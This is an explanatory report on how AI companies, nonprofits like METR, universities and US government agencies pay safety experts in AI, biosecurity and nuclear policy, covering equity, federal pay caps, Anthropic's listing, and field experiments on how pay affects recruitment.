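# Pay competition for safety experts in AI, biosecurity and nuclear policy

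## Who competes for safety experts, and how their pay is set

Safety experts in AI, biosecurity and nuclear policy try to prevent powerful technologies from causing large-scale harm. They work for charities, universities, government agencies and private companies, and their skills usually also qualify them for better-paying jobs in industry. A researcher who can find dangerous behaviour in an AI model can also help train the next model. A virologist who advises a health ministry on outbreaks could design vaccines for a drug company, and an engineer who checks a reactor's design for a regulator could work for the company that designed it.

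Employers with less to spend do some work that richer ones cannot do for themselves. Independent evaluators, for example, are organisations outside the AI companies that test the companies' models or review their safety practices. They are useful because they do not answer to the companies they assess, but for the same reason they cannot pay their staff in those companies' shares. Regulators are in much the same position with drug makers and reactor developers.

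The importance of pay competition depends on how large the pay gaps are, how they affect hiring, and whether philanthropic funders (the foundations and wealthy individuals who pay for much of the nonprofit work) can close them. A pay gap is the difference in total compensation between two employers for the same person, or for people with similar skill and seniority. A large gap may not do much damage, because some people accept lower pay for work they believe in. Some posts also stay empty because hiring is slow or because too few people have the training, which a bigger salary budget would not fix soon.

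### The experts and their employers

| Field | Typical experts | Employers that tend to pay more | Employers that tend to pay less |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | Machine-learning researchers, evaluators, AI policy analysts | Frontier AI companies, other technology firms | Research nonprofits, independent evaluators, universities, government AI institutes |
| Biosecurity | Virologists, bioengineers, health-security analysts | Drug and biotechnology companies, DNA-synthesis firms, AI companies | Policy institutes, universities, public health and defence agencies |
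| Nuclear policy | Nuclear engineers, regulatory staff, arms control analysts | Reactor developers, electric utilities, weapons contractors | Regulators, foreign and energy ministries, arms control nonprofits, universities |

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose models. Machine-learning researchers in AI safety study how to make these models behave as their developers intend. Evaluators build and run tests for dangerous abilities, such as skill at breaking into computer systems, and policy analysts work on the laws and standards that govern the companies. Unlike in biosecurity and nuclear policy, the best-paying competitors for safety experts in AI run large safety teams themselves. A researcher who leaves a nonprofit for Anthropic may continue the same research with far more computing power. The pay gap in AI therefore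 moves people between safety employers as well as out of safety work, and any harm it does falls mostly on jobs that need someone from outside the companies.

Biosecurity is work to prevent, detect and respond to deliberate or accidental releases of dangerous biological agents. Virologists in the field study these agents, bioengineers build tools such as sensors and vaccines, and health-security analysts plan for epidemics and draft rules for laboratories. Drug and biotechnology companies recruit virologists and bioengineers mainly to work on commercial products. DNA-synthesis firms, which make DNA to order, also hire some biosecurity specialists to screen orders for the genetic sequences of dangerous viruses.

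In *Build the Biotechnology Workforce of the Future*, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress created to advise it, reported that industry demand for workers who know new vaccine platforms, AI-driven biotechnology and gene therapies has been strong since 2017 and exceeds supply. The commission also found that the US federal government has very few biotechnology experts, many of them fully occupied with existing programmes, and very few officials at assistant secretary level or above with training in the life sciences. Pay is not necessarily the reason, since the government may have opened few posts for biologists.

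Nuclear policy covers arms control, non-proliferation, weapons security and the regulation of civil nuclear power, and different employers compete for experts in each. An engineer at a regulator can move to a utility or to a company developing a new type of reactor. A weapons specialist can move to a contractor that runs laboratories or builds delivery systems for the military. Arms control analysts, who specialise in treaties and how to verify them, have fewer commercial employers to choose from, so nonprofit and government budgets may affect their pay more than competing offers do.

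### How each employer sets pay

A company pays as much as it needs to hire someone, up to what it thinks that person is worth. A candidate can show the recruiter a competing offer, and the recruiter may respond with a better one. No donor or pay statute limits the amount. Utilities and large drug companies tend to follow salary bands more closely than young technology firms do, but they can raise the bands when rivals start hiring away their staff.

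Companies competing for a few AI researchers have offered them far more than ordinary salaries. *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, offers an explanation based on the work of the economist Sherwin Rosen. Rosen argued that small differences in ability lead to very large differences in pay when one person's work reaches a huge market and several weaker workers cannot replace one better one. Epoch argues that both conditions hold at a frontier AI company. An improvement to a model reaches every user at once, which for ChatGPT means close to a billion people. Computing power limits how many large experiments a company can run, so extra staff add little. Suppose a company can run ten such experiments at a time, and a top researcher gets useful insights from three while a very good one gets them from two. A second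 very good researcher would mostly get the same insights as the first.

Epoch argues that competition between the companies raises pay further, because a company that expects a vast reward for coming first will pay heavily for a slight edge. Top researchers also know the results of costly experiments that rivals have not run. Epoch supports all this with argument rather than measurement, and concedes that it knows no good way to quantify a researcher's quality. The argument also concerns only a small group at the top, and most safety researchers never receive such offers. If the argument is right, the companies will keep bidding for the best people however many staff they already have.

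AI companies and biotechnology start-ups offer much of their pay as equity, meaning shares or share-like units whose value depends on the company's later price. Employees typically earn their shares in instalments over several years and give up part of them if they leave early. Equity therefore helps companies keep people as well as attract them, but nonprofits and governments cannot offer it.

A nonprofit starts with a sum of money, often a grant for a set purpose and number of years, and divides it among the people it needs. Unless the funder adds money, paying each person more means hiring fewer people. The nonprofit also has to consider its donors, some of whom see a high salary at a charity as a sign of waste.

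US tax law also requires nonprofits' pay to be "reasonable". The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, defines reasonable compensation in *Intermediate sanctions* as the value that would "ordinarily be paid for like services by a like enterprise under ...". This standard sets no dollar ceiling. The IRS's *Rebuttable presumption* explains how a nonprofit can have the pay of its insiders, broadly the people with substantial influence over it, presumed reasonable unless the IRS shows otherwise. Board members with no conflict of interest must approve the pay in advance, rely on data about comparable pay, and record their reasons promptly. The comparison can include for-profit employers, so the rule allows higher salaries than charities sometimes suppose.

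Universities pay largely by rank, from doctoral student to postdoc (a temporary research post after the doctorate) and then through the grades of professor. Each rank has a customary pay range that varies by subject. Professors can use outside offers to negotiate their pay, which is usually not possible for postdocs on fixed grants. Epoch's ballpark figures for AI pay range from around $50,000 a year for a postdoc to over $30 million for the most sought-after company researchers.

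Governments mostly use grade scales, which tie pay to the level of the post and the holder's time in it. Many also have a pay cap, a legal or administrative limit on what a public employer may pay. The main US scale, the General Schedule, has 15 grades with 10 steps in each. Employees on this scale also receive a locality payment based on the cost of labour in their area. It adds between 17.06 and 46.34 per cent to the national rate, according to *January 2026 Pay Schedules* (2026) from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the agency that administers federal pay.

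A specialist in Washington at GS-15, the top General Schedule grade, earns $169,279 at step 1, and each further step adds about $5,640, according to OPM's *Salary Table 2026-DCB*. A legal cap of $197,200 takes effect at step 6, which would otherwise pay slightly more, so steps 6 to 10 all pay the same amount. Without the cap, step 10 would pay about $220,000. OPM's director, Kupor (2025), explains in *January 2026 Pay Adjustments* that the law limits General Schedule pay, including locality pay, to the rate for level IV of the Executive Schedule, the separate scale for senior political appointees.

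The cap limits more salaries in expensive cities, because locality pay is higher there but the cap is the same. In the San Francisco area, home to OpenAI and Anthropic, FEDweek's *Salary Table 2026-SF* shows GS-15 staff reaching the $197,200 cap at step 3 and GS-14 staff reaching it at step 9. A GS-14 employee at step 9 who is promoted to GS-15 therefore gets no raise. Some agencies have their own pay scales, but not all of them go above the cap. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US civil reactors, publishes separate grade tables, but its *General Grade Salary Table 2026-DFW* also stops at $197,200.

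A smaller class of senior scientific and professional posts can pay up to $228,000 if the agency has a certified performance appraisal system. Most civilian staff got a 1 per cent raise in 2026. President Trump plans no raise for most of them in 2027, according to Federal News Network's *Trump officially plans for civilian federal pay freeze in 2027* (2026). The rates become final only when he signs an executive order, usually in December.

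Agencies can sometimes go higher through a special pay authority, a legal power to pay chosen specialists above the normal scale. One such power lets OPM approve higher rates for a whole occupation or area. Under the criteria in OPM's *Special Rates Requests*, one of the accepted reasons is that employers outside the federal government pay significantly more. Another power, critical position pay, covers single posts that need an extremely high level of expertise. Kupor (2026) announced looser rules for it in August in *Final Regulations for Critical Position Pay Authority*. Agencies may now request up to $253,100 without showing "exceptional circumstances", and OPM can approve more where market evidence supports it.

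Critical position pay could cover an AI evaluator, a virologist or a reactor physicist, but the law limits it to 800 posts across the whole government at any one time. Kupor acknowledges that agencies have used it sparingly. In May 2026 the president approved it for up to 400 posts, half the legal limit, at salaries of up to $400,000. The White House memorandum, *Approving Critical Position Pay Authority for National Security Investment Workforce*, reserves these posts for investment programmes related to national security. An agency that wanted to match a company's offer to a safety researcher would have to make a separate case for one of the remaining posts.

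### Base salary and total compensation

Total compensation is the annual value of base salary, bonus, equity and employer benefits. The IRS uses a similar definition when it judges whether a nonprofit's pay is reasonable, including salary, bonuses, severance, deferred pay and most fringe benefits. Base salary's share of the total varies so much between employers that comparing one employer's base salary with another's total compensation is misleading.

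Suppose that a nonprofit and an AI company make offers to the same researcher. The numbers are invented.

| Per year | Nonprofit | AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Base salary | $160,000 | $300,000 |
| Bonus | $0 | $50,000 |
| Equity | $0 | $400,000 |
| Benefits | $40,000 | $50,000 |
| Total compensation | $200,000 | $800,000 |

The company pays four times as much as the nonprofit in total compensation but not quite twice as much in base salary, which leaves out the largest item in the company's offer. Comparing the company's total with the nonprofit's base gives a ratio of five, and comparing the company's base with the nonprofit's total gives one and a half. Both mistakes are easy to make because job advertisements and government pay tables usually give salary, while news stories about AI researchers usually give the whole package. The $197,200 at the top of the General Schedule, for example,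 excludes the federal pension and the employer's share of health insurance, so comparing it with an AI company's total package makes the gap look wider than it is.

Even a proper comparison of total pay holds only at a given share price. If the invented company's shares lose half their value, its offer falls to $600,000 and the ratio to three. If the shares double, the ratio rises to six, though neither employer has changed its terms. Anthropic's staff face this uncertainty. The company published its filing for a stock market listing in October 2026 with the share price and target valuation left blank, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Media reports put the possible valuation between $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion. A fixed stake in the company would be worth a third more at the top of that range than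 at the bottom.

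## What AI companies, nonprofits and universities pay

Frontier AI companies pay safety researchers far more than nonprofits and universities do, though most of the difference between them and a well-funded nonprofit is equity. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, advertised base salaries in 2026 that were about as high as OpenAI's for safety researchers, but it has no shares to offer. University postdocs earn a small fraction of the base salary at either organization.

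### Advertised salaries

One of OpenAI's safety openings is for work on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that leads to more capable AI systems. The researcher would prepare safeguards in case people lose control of that process, for example by stress-testing the monitors that watch for model misbehaviour. In October 2026 OpenAI advertised the job, *Researcher, Recursive Self-Improvement Safety*, at a base salary of $380,000 to $500,000, plus equity and, for eligible staff, a performance bonus. In June it had advertised the same job at $295,000 to $445,000. The bottom of the range rose by 29 per cent in about four months and the top by 12 per cent.

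The company still offered the lower range, plus equity, for similar work in August. OpenAI's *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations* is for people with at least four years of experience in research engineering and two in AI safety, so it is roughly a mid-career post. OpenAI's *Research Engineer / Research Scientist / AI Systems Engineer, RSI* offered the same range for work on the team that builds the self-improving systems. OpenAI therefore seems to pay salaries for safety work that are no lower than those for comparable work on making models more capable, though the equity grants could differ. The October increase may apply to only one job. In January, OpenAI's *Researcher, Preparedness* (2026) had offered $310,000 to $460,000, slightly more than the August posts, so the company's safety salaries did not rise steadily through the year.

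METR's *Member of Technical Staff*, the nonprofit's main opening for researchers in the first half of 2026, offered $286,000 to $503,000. METR had merged several jobs into this one, from research engineer to research team leader, so the range covers very different levels of seniority. Another advertisement, METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, offered a base salary of $250,000 to $450,000, with the possibility of much more for exceptional people. METR's *Careers* page describes its base salaries as "competitive with top AI labs", and the advertised figures support that. They have risen considerably since around the end of 2023, when METR was offering research scientists $158,000 to $365,000.

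METR may be unusual. Redwood Research, Apollo Research, FAR.AI and AVERI also research or evaluate AI safety, but they have different funders and do not all hire in the Bay Area, so METR's salaries are a poor guide to theirs. METR's salaries are an even worse guide to pay at policy nonprofits, which mostly hire people with other skills. US charities report the pay of their leaders and best-paid staff on Form 990, an annual tax return. These returns show actual rather than advertised pay, but they come out long after the year they cover, which is a serious drawback when salaries change as fast as METR's have.

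Universities are much further behind. Epoch AI, drawing on National Science Foundation data, estimates that a postdoc earns about $50,000, less than a fifth of METR's lowest salary for technical staff. Even Anthropic's temporary safety fellows get $3,850 a week, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's $445,000 Job Seeks 'Tasteful And Strategic' Talent to Solve AI Problems*. Over a full year, that would be about $200,000, or four times a postdoc's pay.

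Professors' pay is harder to compare. Epoch bases its estimate for tenure-track professors on the 2024 Taulbee survey of computer scientists. US universities usually pay professors for nine months of the year, and many professors earn more through summer research grants or consulting, so their salaries understate their income. Some also highly value tenure, which no company offers.

### Company shares

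OpenAI does not advertise how much equity it gives a researcher, but Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing allows a rough estimate of its average equity per employee. Anthropic spent $1.711 billion on personnel in the third quarter of 2026, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (2026). With about 5,300 employees, that is roughly $323,000 each for the quarter, or $1.29 million a year. About $1.1 billion of the quarter's total was stock-based compensation, the accounting cost of the equity that staff earned in the period, which comes to around $830,000 per person a year. The other $460,000 covers salaries, bonuses, benefits and payroll taxes.

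These averages are probably well above what a typical employee receives, because a few senior people with large grants pull them up. They also cover the whole workforce, most of which does not work on safety.

On the other hand, they leave out much of the equity. Anthropic grants many of its staff restricted stock units (RSUs), which usually turn into shares over four years of work. These RSUs also depended on the company going public, so under accounting rules Anthropic had recorded no cost for them by the end of June and planned to start only in the quarter of the listing. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* (2026) put the unrecorded cost at $23.7 billion, which the company expects to book over a weighted average of about 2.1 years. As a crude estimate, spreading that cost evenly over the period and across 5,300 people would add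 about $2 million per person per year.

When Anthropic listed, NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old* (2026) valued all outstanding options and RSUs at $232.5 billion, or nearly $44 million per employee. This wealth accumulated over several years of grants, many of them made when the shares were worth far less, so it should not be compared with a nonprofit's annual salary. Option holders can buy shares at an average of $2.91 each, against a listing price of $83, but someone who joins now cannot get those terms. The $44 million therefore overstates what a nonprofit has to compete with when it recruits a person from outside Anthropic. It is relevant to recruiting current Anthropic employees, who would lose any shares they have not yet earned if they left.

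### Pay by employer and role

All figures are per year. Advertised ranges are base salaries and leave out equity, bonuses and benefits.

| Employer and role | Base salary | Total compensation | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, self-improvement safety researcher | $380,000–$500,000 | Not published | October 2026 | OpenAI, job advertisement |
| Same post, earlier range | $295,000–$445,000 | Not published | June 2026 | OpenAI, job-board copy |
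| OpenAI, frontier risk researcher | $295,000–$445,000 | Not published | August 2026 | OpenAI, job advertisement |
| OpenAI, mid-level researcher | Not separated | About $1 million | May 2026 | Epoch AI, from self-reported data |
| Most sought-after company researchers | Not separated | Over $30 million | May 2026 | Epoch AI, from press reports |
| Anthropic, average of all staff | Not separated | $1.29 million in cost to the company, without RSUs | July–September 2026 | TechRadar, press report of a company filing |
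| Anthropic, safety fellow | About $200,000 if paid all year | Not published | May 2026 | IBTimes UK, press report |
| METR, technical staff | $286,000–$503,000 | Base plus benefits, no equity | June 2026 | METR, job-board copy |
| University postdoc | About $50,000 | Not separated | May 2026 | Epoch AI, from survey data |
| US government, GS-15 specialist in Washington | $169,279–$197,200 | Base plus pension and health insurance | 2026 | Official pay table |

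### The gap for one mid-level researcher

For researchers who could join either, METR, a nonprofit, pays a slightly higher base salary than OpenAI's safety teams. The middle of METR's range for technical staff is about $394,000, compared with $370,000 for OpenAI's August range.

The best available figure for total compensation is Epoch's rough estimate of $1 million for researchers at two middle grades at OpenAI, which comes from pay that employees reported on the website Levels.fyi. Subtracting the $370,000 salary leaves $630,000, which the calculation below treats as equity, although some of it may be bonus. The calculation excludes benefits, which would add broadly similar amounts to both sides and narrow the ratio a little.

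| Measure | OpenAI | METR | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base salary | $370,000 | $394,000 | 0.9 |
| Total compensation | $1,000,000 | $394,000 | 2.5 |
| Total if the shares lose half their value | $685,000 | $394,000 | 1.7 |
| Total if the shares rise 3.2 times | $2,390,000 | $394,000 | 6.1 |

Between April and November 2026, Anthropic's shares rose by the amount in the last row. With OpenAI's higher October salary range, the ratio would be 1.1 on base salary and 2.7 on total compensation.

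These ratios are imprecise. Epoch's figure covers OpenAI researchers in general, so applying it to safety staff assumes that they get similar equity. The matching salary ranges suggest this but do not prove it. The middle of an advertised range is also not what the average employee earns. METR's range is so wide that a junior recruit near the bottom would earn over $100,000 less than the figure in the table. A mid-level OpenAI researcher's total compensation would be about 3.5 times that recruit's, although OpenAI might pay a junior researcher less too.

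The same OpenAI researcher earns about seven times as much as a postdoc in base salary and 20 times as much in total compensation. The researcher earns about twice the base salary of a US government specialist at the $197,200 cap and five times the total compensation, before counting the federal pension. On base salary alone, METR appears to have closed the gap and the government appears to be within reach of doing so, but in total compensation METR still pays less and the government is not within reach.

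### What the Anthropic listing changed

Staff at a private company can usually sell their shares only when the company arranges a sale. Anthropic arranged one in April 2026, in which selected shareholders, including current and former employees, sold about $4.66 billion of shares at $25.91 each, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026). The company listed on the Nasdaq in November at $83 a share. The shares closed at $97.17 on the first day, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Shares worth $400,000 in April were therefore worth about $1.28 million at the listing price and $1.5 million at the first day's close.

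Anyone who compared an Anthropic offer with a nonprofit's in April, using the price at the time, would have badly underestimated the Anthropic offer. A researcher who joins at today's price could instead end up with much less than the offer suggests. Investors' estimates of the company's value fell from as much as $2 trillion in early October to as little as $1.1 trillion in November, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). On the first day of trading, the shares reached $115 and then fell back.

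Staff could not sell all their shares at once. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reported that they could sell 10 per cent on the first day and another 35 per cent after Anthropic's first results as a listed company, early in 2027. After that most employees must use a trading plan that fixes the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. Many will have to wait 60 days between setting up a plan and selling, twice the legal minimum. Taxes will also reduce the proceeds.

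Even so, staff, former staff and some other shareholders could sell up to 316 million shares on the first day, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*. Those shares were worth about $31 billion at that day's closing price.

The listing also affects job candidates. They can now look up the price of an Anthropic share and can expect to sell it eventually without waiting for the company to find a buyer. They therefore have less reason to discount the equity when comparing an offer with a nonprofit's salary, which effectively widens the pay gap even if Anthropic grants the same dollar amount of shares as before. Google DeepMind's staff have long been in this position because their parent company, Alphabet, is listed. OpenAI was still private in November 2026, though The Paypers reported that it could list as early as 2027.

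### Pay at the very top

Epoch estimates that the most sought-after researchers at frontier AI companies earn more than ten times as much as most of their colleagues. It attributes the gap to the size of the market their work reaches and the scarcity of large experiments.

Its evidence that reach raises pay at the top comes from other occupations. In US Bureau of Labor Statistics data, actors at the 90th percentile earn 4.2 times the median for actors, while truck drivers at the 90th percentile earn 1.4 times the median for truck drivers. This fits the theory, since a film can reach any number of viewers and a truck driver serves one customer at a time. But actors differ from truck drivers in many other ways, and the comparison does not test whether reach explains pay at AI companies.

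If Epoch is right, very high pay is weak evidence of very high ability. A researcher who earns 100 times as much as a postdoc may be nowhere near 100 times better. This is somewhat encouraging for nonprofits, because an evaluator that cannot afford the most expensive researchers may lose proportionally much less in research quality than the difference in pay, provided it can hire people just below them.

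A nonprofit evaluator cannot draw on the value of its work to match AI companies' salaries. A company can earn money from every user of an improved model. A nonprofit that finds a dangerous flaw in the same model may protect just as many people, but those people do not pay for it, so its budget depends on what funders will give, however useful the finding is.

It is unclear how far the argument applies to safety researchers inside the companies. A better safeguard reaches every user too, and safety experiments use the same scarce computing power, so the best safety researchers might command a similar premium. But the highest figures come from press reports about companies recruiting people to build more capable models, such as Meta's alleged $100 million packages for OpenAI researchers. Epoch has no separate estimate for safety staff.

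The supply of top researchers also affects pay. In a model by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty that Epoch discusses, researchers of the same quality increasingly find the same ideas, so each additional one adds much less than the last. A company that already had many excellent safety researchers would then have little reason to pay a huge sum for another. Epoch still expects top pay to rise further, partly because people with good research judgement and management experience will be able to direct large numbers of AI systems. Such people lead nonprofit research teams, so the pay gap between companies and nonprofits could grow fastest for the staff nonprofits would find hardest to replace.

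### Engineers, operations and policy staff

METR's salaries vary widely by role. Its *Platform Engineer, Application Security* offered $328,000 to $579,000 in August 2026, more than the range for researchers. METR (2026) offered $286,000 to $429,000 for an engineer to run its cloud systems. Operations staff earn much less. METR's *Operations Lead* offered $181,000 to $240,000 in April 2025, and its *Head of Operations*, a more senior post, offered $209,000 to $276,000 the year before. Operations salaries may have risen since, but the top of the lead's range was well below the lowest salary for technical staff in 2026.

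This is probably because METR pays each kind of worker what they could earn elsewhere. Almost any technology company needs security engineers, so METR has to compete with all of them. More people can do operations work well, and Epoch's argument about scarce experiments does not apply to it. An operations manager who moves from METR to an AI company would therefore probably gain less in salary than a researcher at the top of the field. Equity could still make the total gap large, because a company can grant shares to any employee, and a modest grant would add proportionally more to a $210,000 salary than to a $400,000 one.

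For policy staff, the pay gap depends even more on the person. A policy analyst who understands AI models well enough to work for OpenAI or Anthropic may have the option of a job that includes equity. An analyst whose experience is mainly in legislation is more likely to choose between a think tank, a university and a government post. A nonprofit that raised all its salaries by the same percentage would therefore spend part of the money on people AI companies were not trying to hire.

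## How a pay gap changes who applies, accepts and stays

Some safety researchers who could earn $1 million at OpenAI would rather work at METR for $394,000. Besides pay, they also weigh the purpose of the work, the freedom to publish, the colleagues, the equipment and the jobs the role could lead to. A pay gap changes a person's choice only when it exceeds what the lower-paying job's advantages are worth to that person.

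A mid-level researcher who chooses METR over OpenAI gives up about $606,000 a year. Someone willing to give up to $700,000 a year to work for an independent evaluator would take METR's offer, while someone willing to give up only $300,000 would refuse it. Economists use the term "compensating differential" for the pay a worker gives up, or demands, because of a job's other features.

Some of those features favour the company. A researcher who needs a lot of computing power may prefer OpenAI at equal pay, and a nonprofit would then have to pay more than OpenAI to hire that person. Roach and Sauermann (2010), in *A taste for science?*, found that PhD students who preferred industrial jobs cared more about access to resources and salary than those who preferred academic careers.

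Because people value these features differently, an employer usually loses candidates gradually as the pay gap widens. Suppose ten candidates would give up at most $50,000, $100,000 and so on up to $500,000 a year to work at a nonprofit. Seven would still choose it if the gap were $200,000, but only three would if it were $400,000.

People also make the comparison more than once. Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2013), in *Strengthening State Capabilities*, model recruitment in two stages. A candidate first decides whether applying is worth the trouble, given what they expect to earn elsewhere. That alternative may have changed by the time the employer makes an offer. They accept if the pay, plus the value they place on public service, at least matches the alternative. Employees can repeat the comparison for as long as they stay, for example when an AI company raises its salaries. An employer may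 therefore have few offers refused despite a wide pay gap, because most of the people it has lost never applied.

### What scientists give up in order to publish

Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, measured this compensating differential by comparing different job offers to the same person. Comparing the salaries of different scientists would be a poor way to measure it, because the most able can often get both high pay and the freedom to publish. The two may therefore appear to go together even if each of these scientists gave up some pay for that freedom.

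Stern surveyed biologists finishing their first postdoc at leading medical centres and universities. His main sample had 66 people with 164 job offers in total, according to Williams (2015), *Scientific workforce*, lecture notes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. For each offer, Stern recorded the baseline salary, whether the employer let researchers publish, how strongly it encouraged them to, and whether they could continue their postdoctoral projects.

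Science-oriented employers, broadly those that allowed these things, offered slightly higher salaries when Stern compared offers across different people, though the difference was not statistically significant. When he compared only offers to the same person, these employers offered about 17 per cent less (an estimated coefficient of −0.19 on the logarithm of salary, which Williams rounds to a 20 per cent discount). The results were similar when he left out academic jobs, so low university salaries do not explain them.

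The sample was small, and Stern had to assume that the employers did not differ in other ways that affected pay. Williams also points out that the biologists may have accepted lower pay because publications would help them get better jobs later, rather than because they enjoyed the work.

Even if researchers accepted 20 per cent less pay for more freedom to publish, that would cover only part of the gap in AI. On a $1 million company offer, the discount would be $200,000, but METR's $394,000 is $606,000, or 61 per cent, lower. The researcher would have to value METR's other advantages at more than $400,000 a year. This is a rough extrapolation from biologists two decades ago, and it may be generous to METR, since AI companies publish some of their safety research too.

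People also differ widely around the average. Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, studied more than 1,900 science and engineering PhD candidates about to look for jobs. Over a third of those most likely to seek industrial research would have given up publishing without extra pay, while some would have refused to give it up for almost any salary.

Candidates who considered themselves highly able, or who had trained at top institutions, wanted more money than others to give up publishing. An employer that allows publication therefore has an advantage in recruiting them over one that doesn't. But they also cost more to hire than other candidates even when they could publish, so a nonprofit that relies on openness to attract strong researchers should still expect to pay them more than weaker ones.

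Scientists may also demand extra pay for giving up control of what they work on. Williams presents a model by Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein in which universities let scientists choose their research strategy and companies tell them to pursue the most profitable one. If a scientist would choose the profitable strategy anyway with probability α, and would otherwise need z in compensation for following it, the company has to pay a premium of (1 − α)z. If α is 60 per cent and z is $100,000, the premium is $40,000. The model suggests that a nonprofit can recruit researchers for less pay if it lets them choose their projects. An evaluator that assigns its staff a fixed list of tests loses some of this advantage.

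### Whether nonprofit staff donate their labour

Another explanation for low nonprofit pay is labour donation, the idea that people who believe in a charity's purpose accept lower pay as a way of contributing to it. A researcher who could earn $300,000 elsewhere but works for $200,000 would in effect be giving the nonprofit $100,000 a year.

Low pay at a charity is weak evidence that its staff are donating labour, because they may have no better offers, or may do easier or more pleasant work. Stern's results show how misleading it can be to compare different people's pay. They also suggest that at least some of what looks like a donation may be pay given up for a more attractive job. The discount persisted when he excluded academic offers, and scientists seem unlikely to donate labour to a drug company's shareholders.

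METR's salaries also count against a simple version of the donated-labour account. METR offers base salaries as high as OpenAI's, which it would have little reason to do if it could rely on donated labour. Its staff may still be donating the equity they could have earned, but this depends on what other offers they had, which payroll data alone doesn't show. A researcher who turned down $1 million may be giving up $606,000 a year, while one with no such offer may be giving up nothing.

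### Whether higher pay attracts less committed people

If committed people will work for less, a funder might worry that higher salaries will attract less committed applicants. Frederico Finan, one of the economists who studied recruitment in Mexico, told the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2013) that an employer offering a penny knows that whoever takes the job loves it, while one offering $100,000 will also attract people "who are in it for the wrong reasons".

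Whether higher pay attracts less committed applicants depends on what committed people could earn elsewhere. In the model by Dal Bó and colleagues, higher pay always improves applicants' average ability. It lowers their average commitment if commitment and ability are unrelated in the population. If abler people also tend to be more committed, and their market pay rises faster than the value they place on public service, higher pay raises both average ability and average commitment.

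Suppose a nonprofit is considering raising a salary from $210,000 to $260,000. One researcher could earn $400,000 elsewhere but values the nonprofit's mission at $150,000 a year, so they would need about $250,000 to join. Another could earn $240,000 elsewhere and doesn't care about the mission. The raise would attract both, and its effect on the nonprofit's average level of commitment depends on how many people of each kind there are.

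Pay can also change what people believe about a job. If candidates take a high salary as a sign that the work does little for others, the most committed may not apply. This harms the employer more than attracting too many uncommitted people, because interviews can screen out some of them but cannot reach people who never applied.

### Three field experiments

In 2011 the Mexican government recruited 350 community development agents to work in poor and often violent municipalities. It advertised the jobs at 106 sites and randomly set the monthly salary at 5,000 pesos (about $500) in 65 of them and 3,750 pesos in the other 41. Dal Bó and colleagues found that the sites offering the higher salary attracted about 26 per cent more applicants, although the difference was not statistically significant.

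Applicants at those sites had earned about 820 pesos a month more in their previous jobs and scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on a reasoning test. The number who had previously earned over 5,500 pesos a month roughly doubled. Contrary to the concern that Finan described, applicants at those sites also scored higher on a questionnaire about their motivation for public service. People who want a job may exaggerate that motivation, but the researchers saw no sign of this.

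Higher pay also raised the share of selected candidates who ended up in a job by 35 per cent, partly because the government found it easier to reach them again. Combining the effects on applications and hiring, the researchers estimated a labour supply elasticity of about 2.15, which means that 1 per cent more pay would bring in about 2.15 per cent more recruits. The government assigned candidates to municipalities at random, so the researchers could also test the effect of working conditions. Candidates were much less likely to take jobs in distant or violent places, and higher pay partly made up for the worse conditions.

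*Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues, 2020) tested the effect of offering career prospects, rather than pay, during a nationwide recruitment drive for a new health care post in Zambia. Offering career opportunities attracted applicants who were less motivated to help others on average, but this difference appeared only among the less talented. The additional talented applicants were just as committed as the others, and they were the ones who got the jobs.

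Health workers recruited in this way visited more households and organised more meetings, according to a summary by the American Economic Association. Vaccination rates and the number of births in health facilities rose. Ashraf and colleagues also report a 25 per cent fall in child malnutrition. The pattern among applicants may have arisen because talented people had other good options, so few would have applied unless they cared about the work. This experiment has the advantage over the Mexican one that it measured what the recruits achieved as well as what they were like when they applied.

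The results from Uganda were less favourable to higher pay. In 2012 BRAC, a large development organisation, was recruiting women as community health promoters. Deserranno's *Financial Incentives as Signals* (2019) varied the monthly earnings BRAC advertised. One part of the study tested how the advertised earnings affected 6,845 women's views of the job. Another tested how they affected who applied, among 4,863 potential applicants.

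Higher advertised earnings attracted 36 per cent more applicants and made BRAC more likely to fill a vacancy. But the women thought a better-paid promoter would do less good for the community, and those who cared most about helping others were less likely to apply. Deserranno found that these women stayed longer and performed better, so BRAC filled more posts but with somewhat weaker recruits.

The difference between Mexico and Uganda may come from what applicants already knew about the jobs. Applicants who know little about a new job besides its pay may infer a lot about the job from the pay. If so, a nonprofit with a public record of useful work may be able to raise salaries with less risk than an unknown one, although none of the experiments tested that.

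### How far the results apply to elite researchers

The Mexican applicants were 27 years old on average, and only 14 per cent had a job when they applied. Both salaries were above what most people in the region earned. A raise may have much less effect on a machine-learning researcher with several offers if the nonprofit still pays far less than its rivals. If METR raised the $394,000 salary by a third, as in Mexico, a mid-level OpenAI researcher would still earn about 1.9 times as much in total compensation.

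The Mexican elasticity of 2.15 is a poor estimate for AI safety. The true figure could be lower because few people have the skills, or higher because Bay Area researchers can change employers without moving house. The estimate also comes from a single recruitment drive, while a nonprofit needs to know how pay affects the size of its staff over several years.

In Mexico, higher pay made the largest difference among people who had earned the most. That effect probably applies more widely, including to safety nonprofits, which compete for people with unusually good alternatives. The finding from Uganda is harder to apply, because a researcher may not take a salary of $450,000 instead of $350,000 as a sign that a nonprofit's work is less useful, especially if AI companies pay far more.

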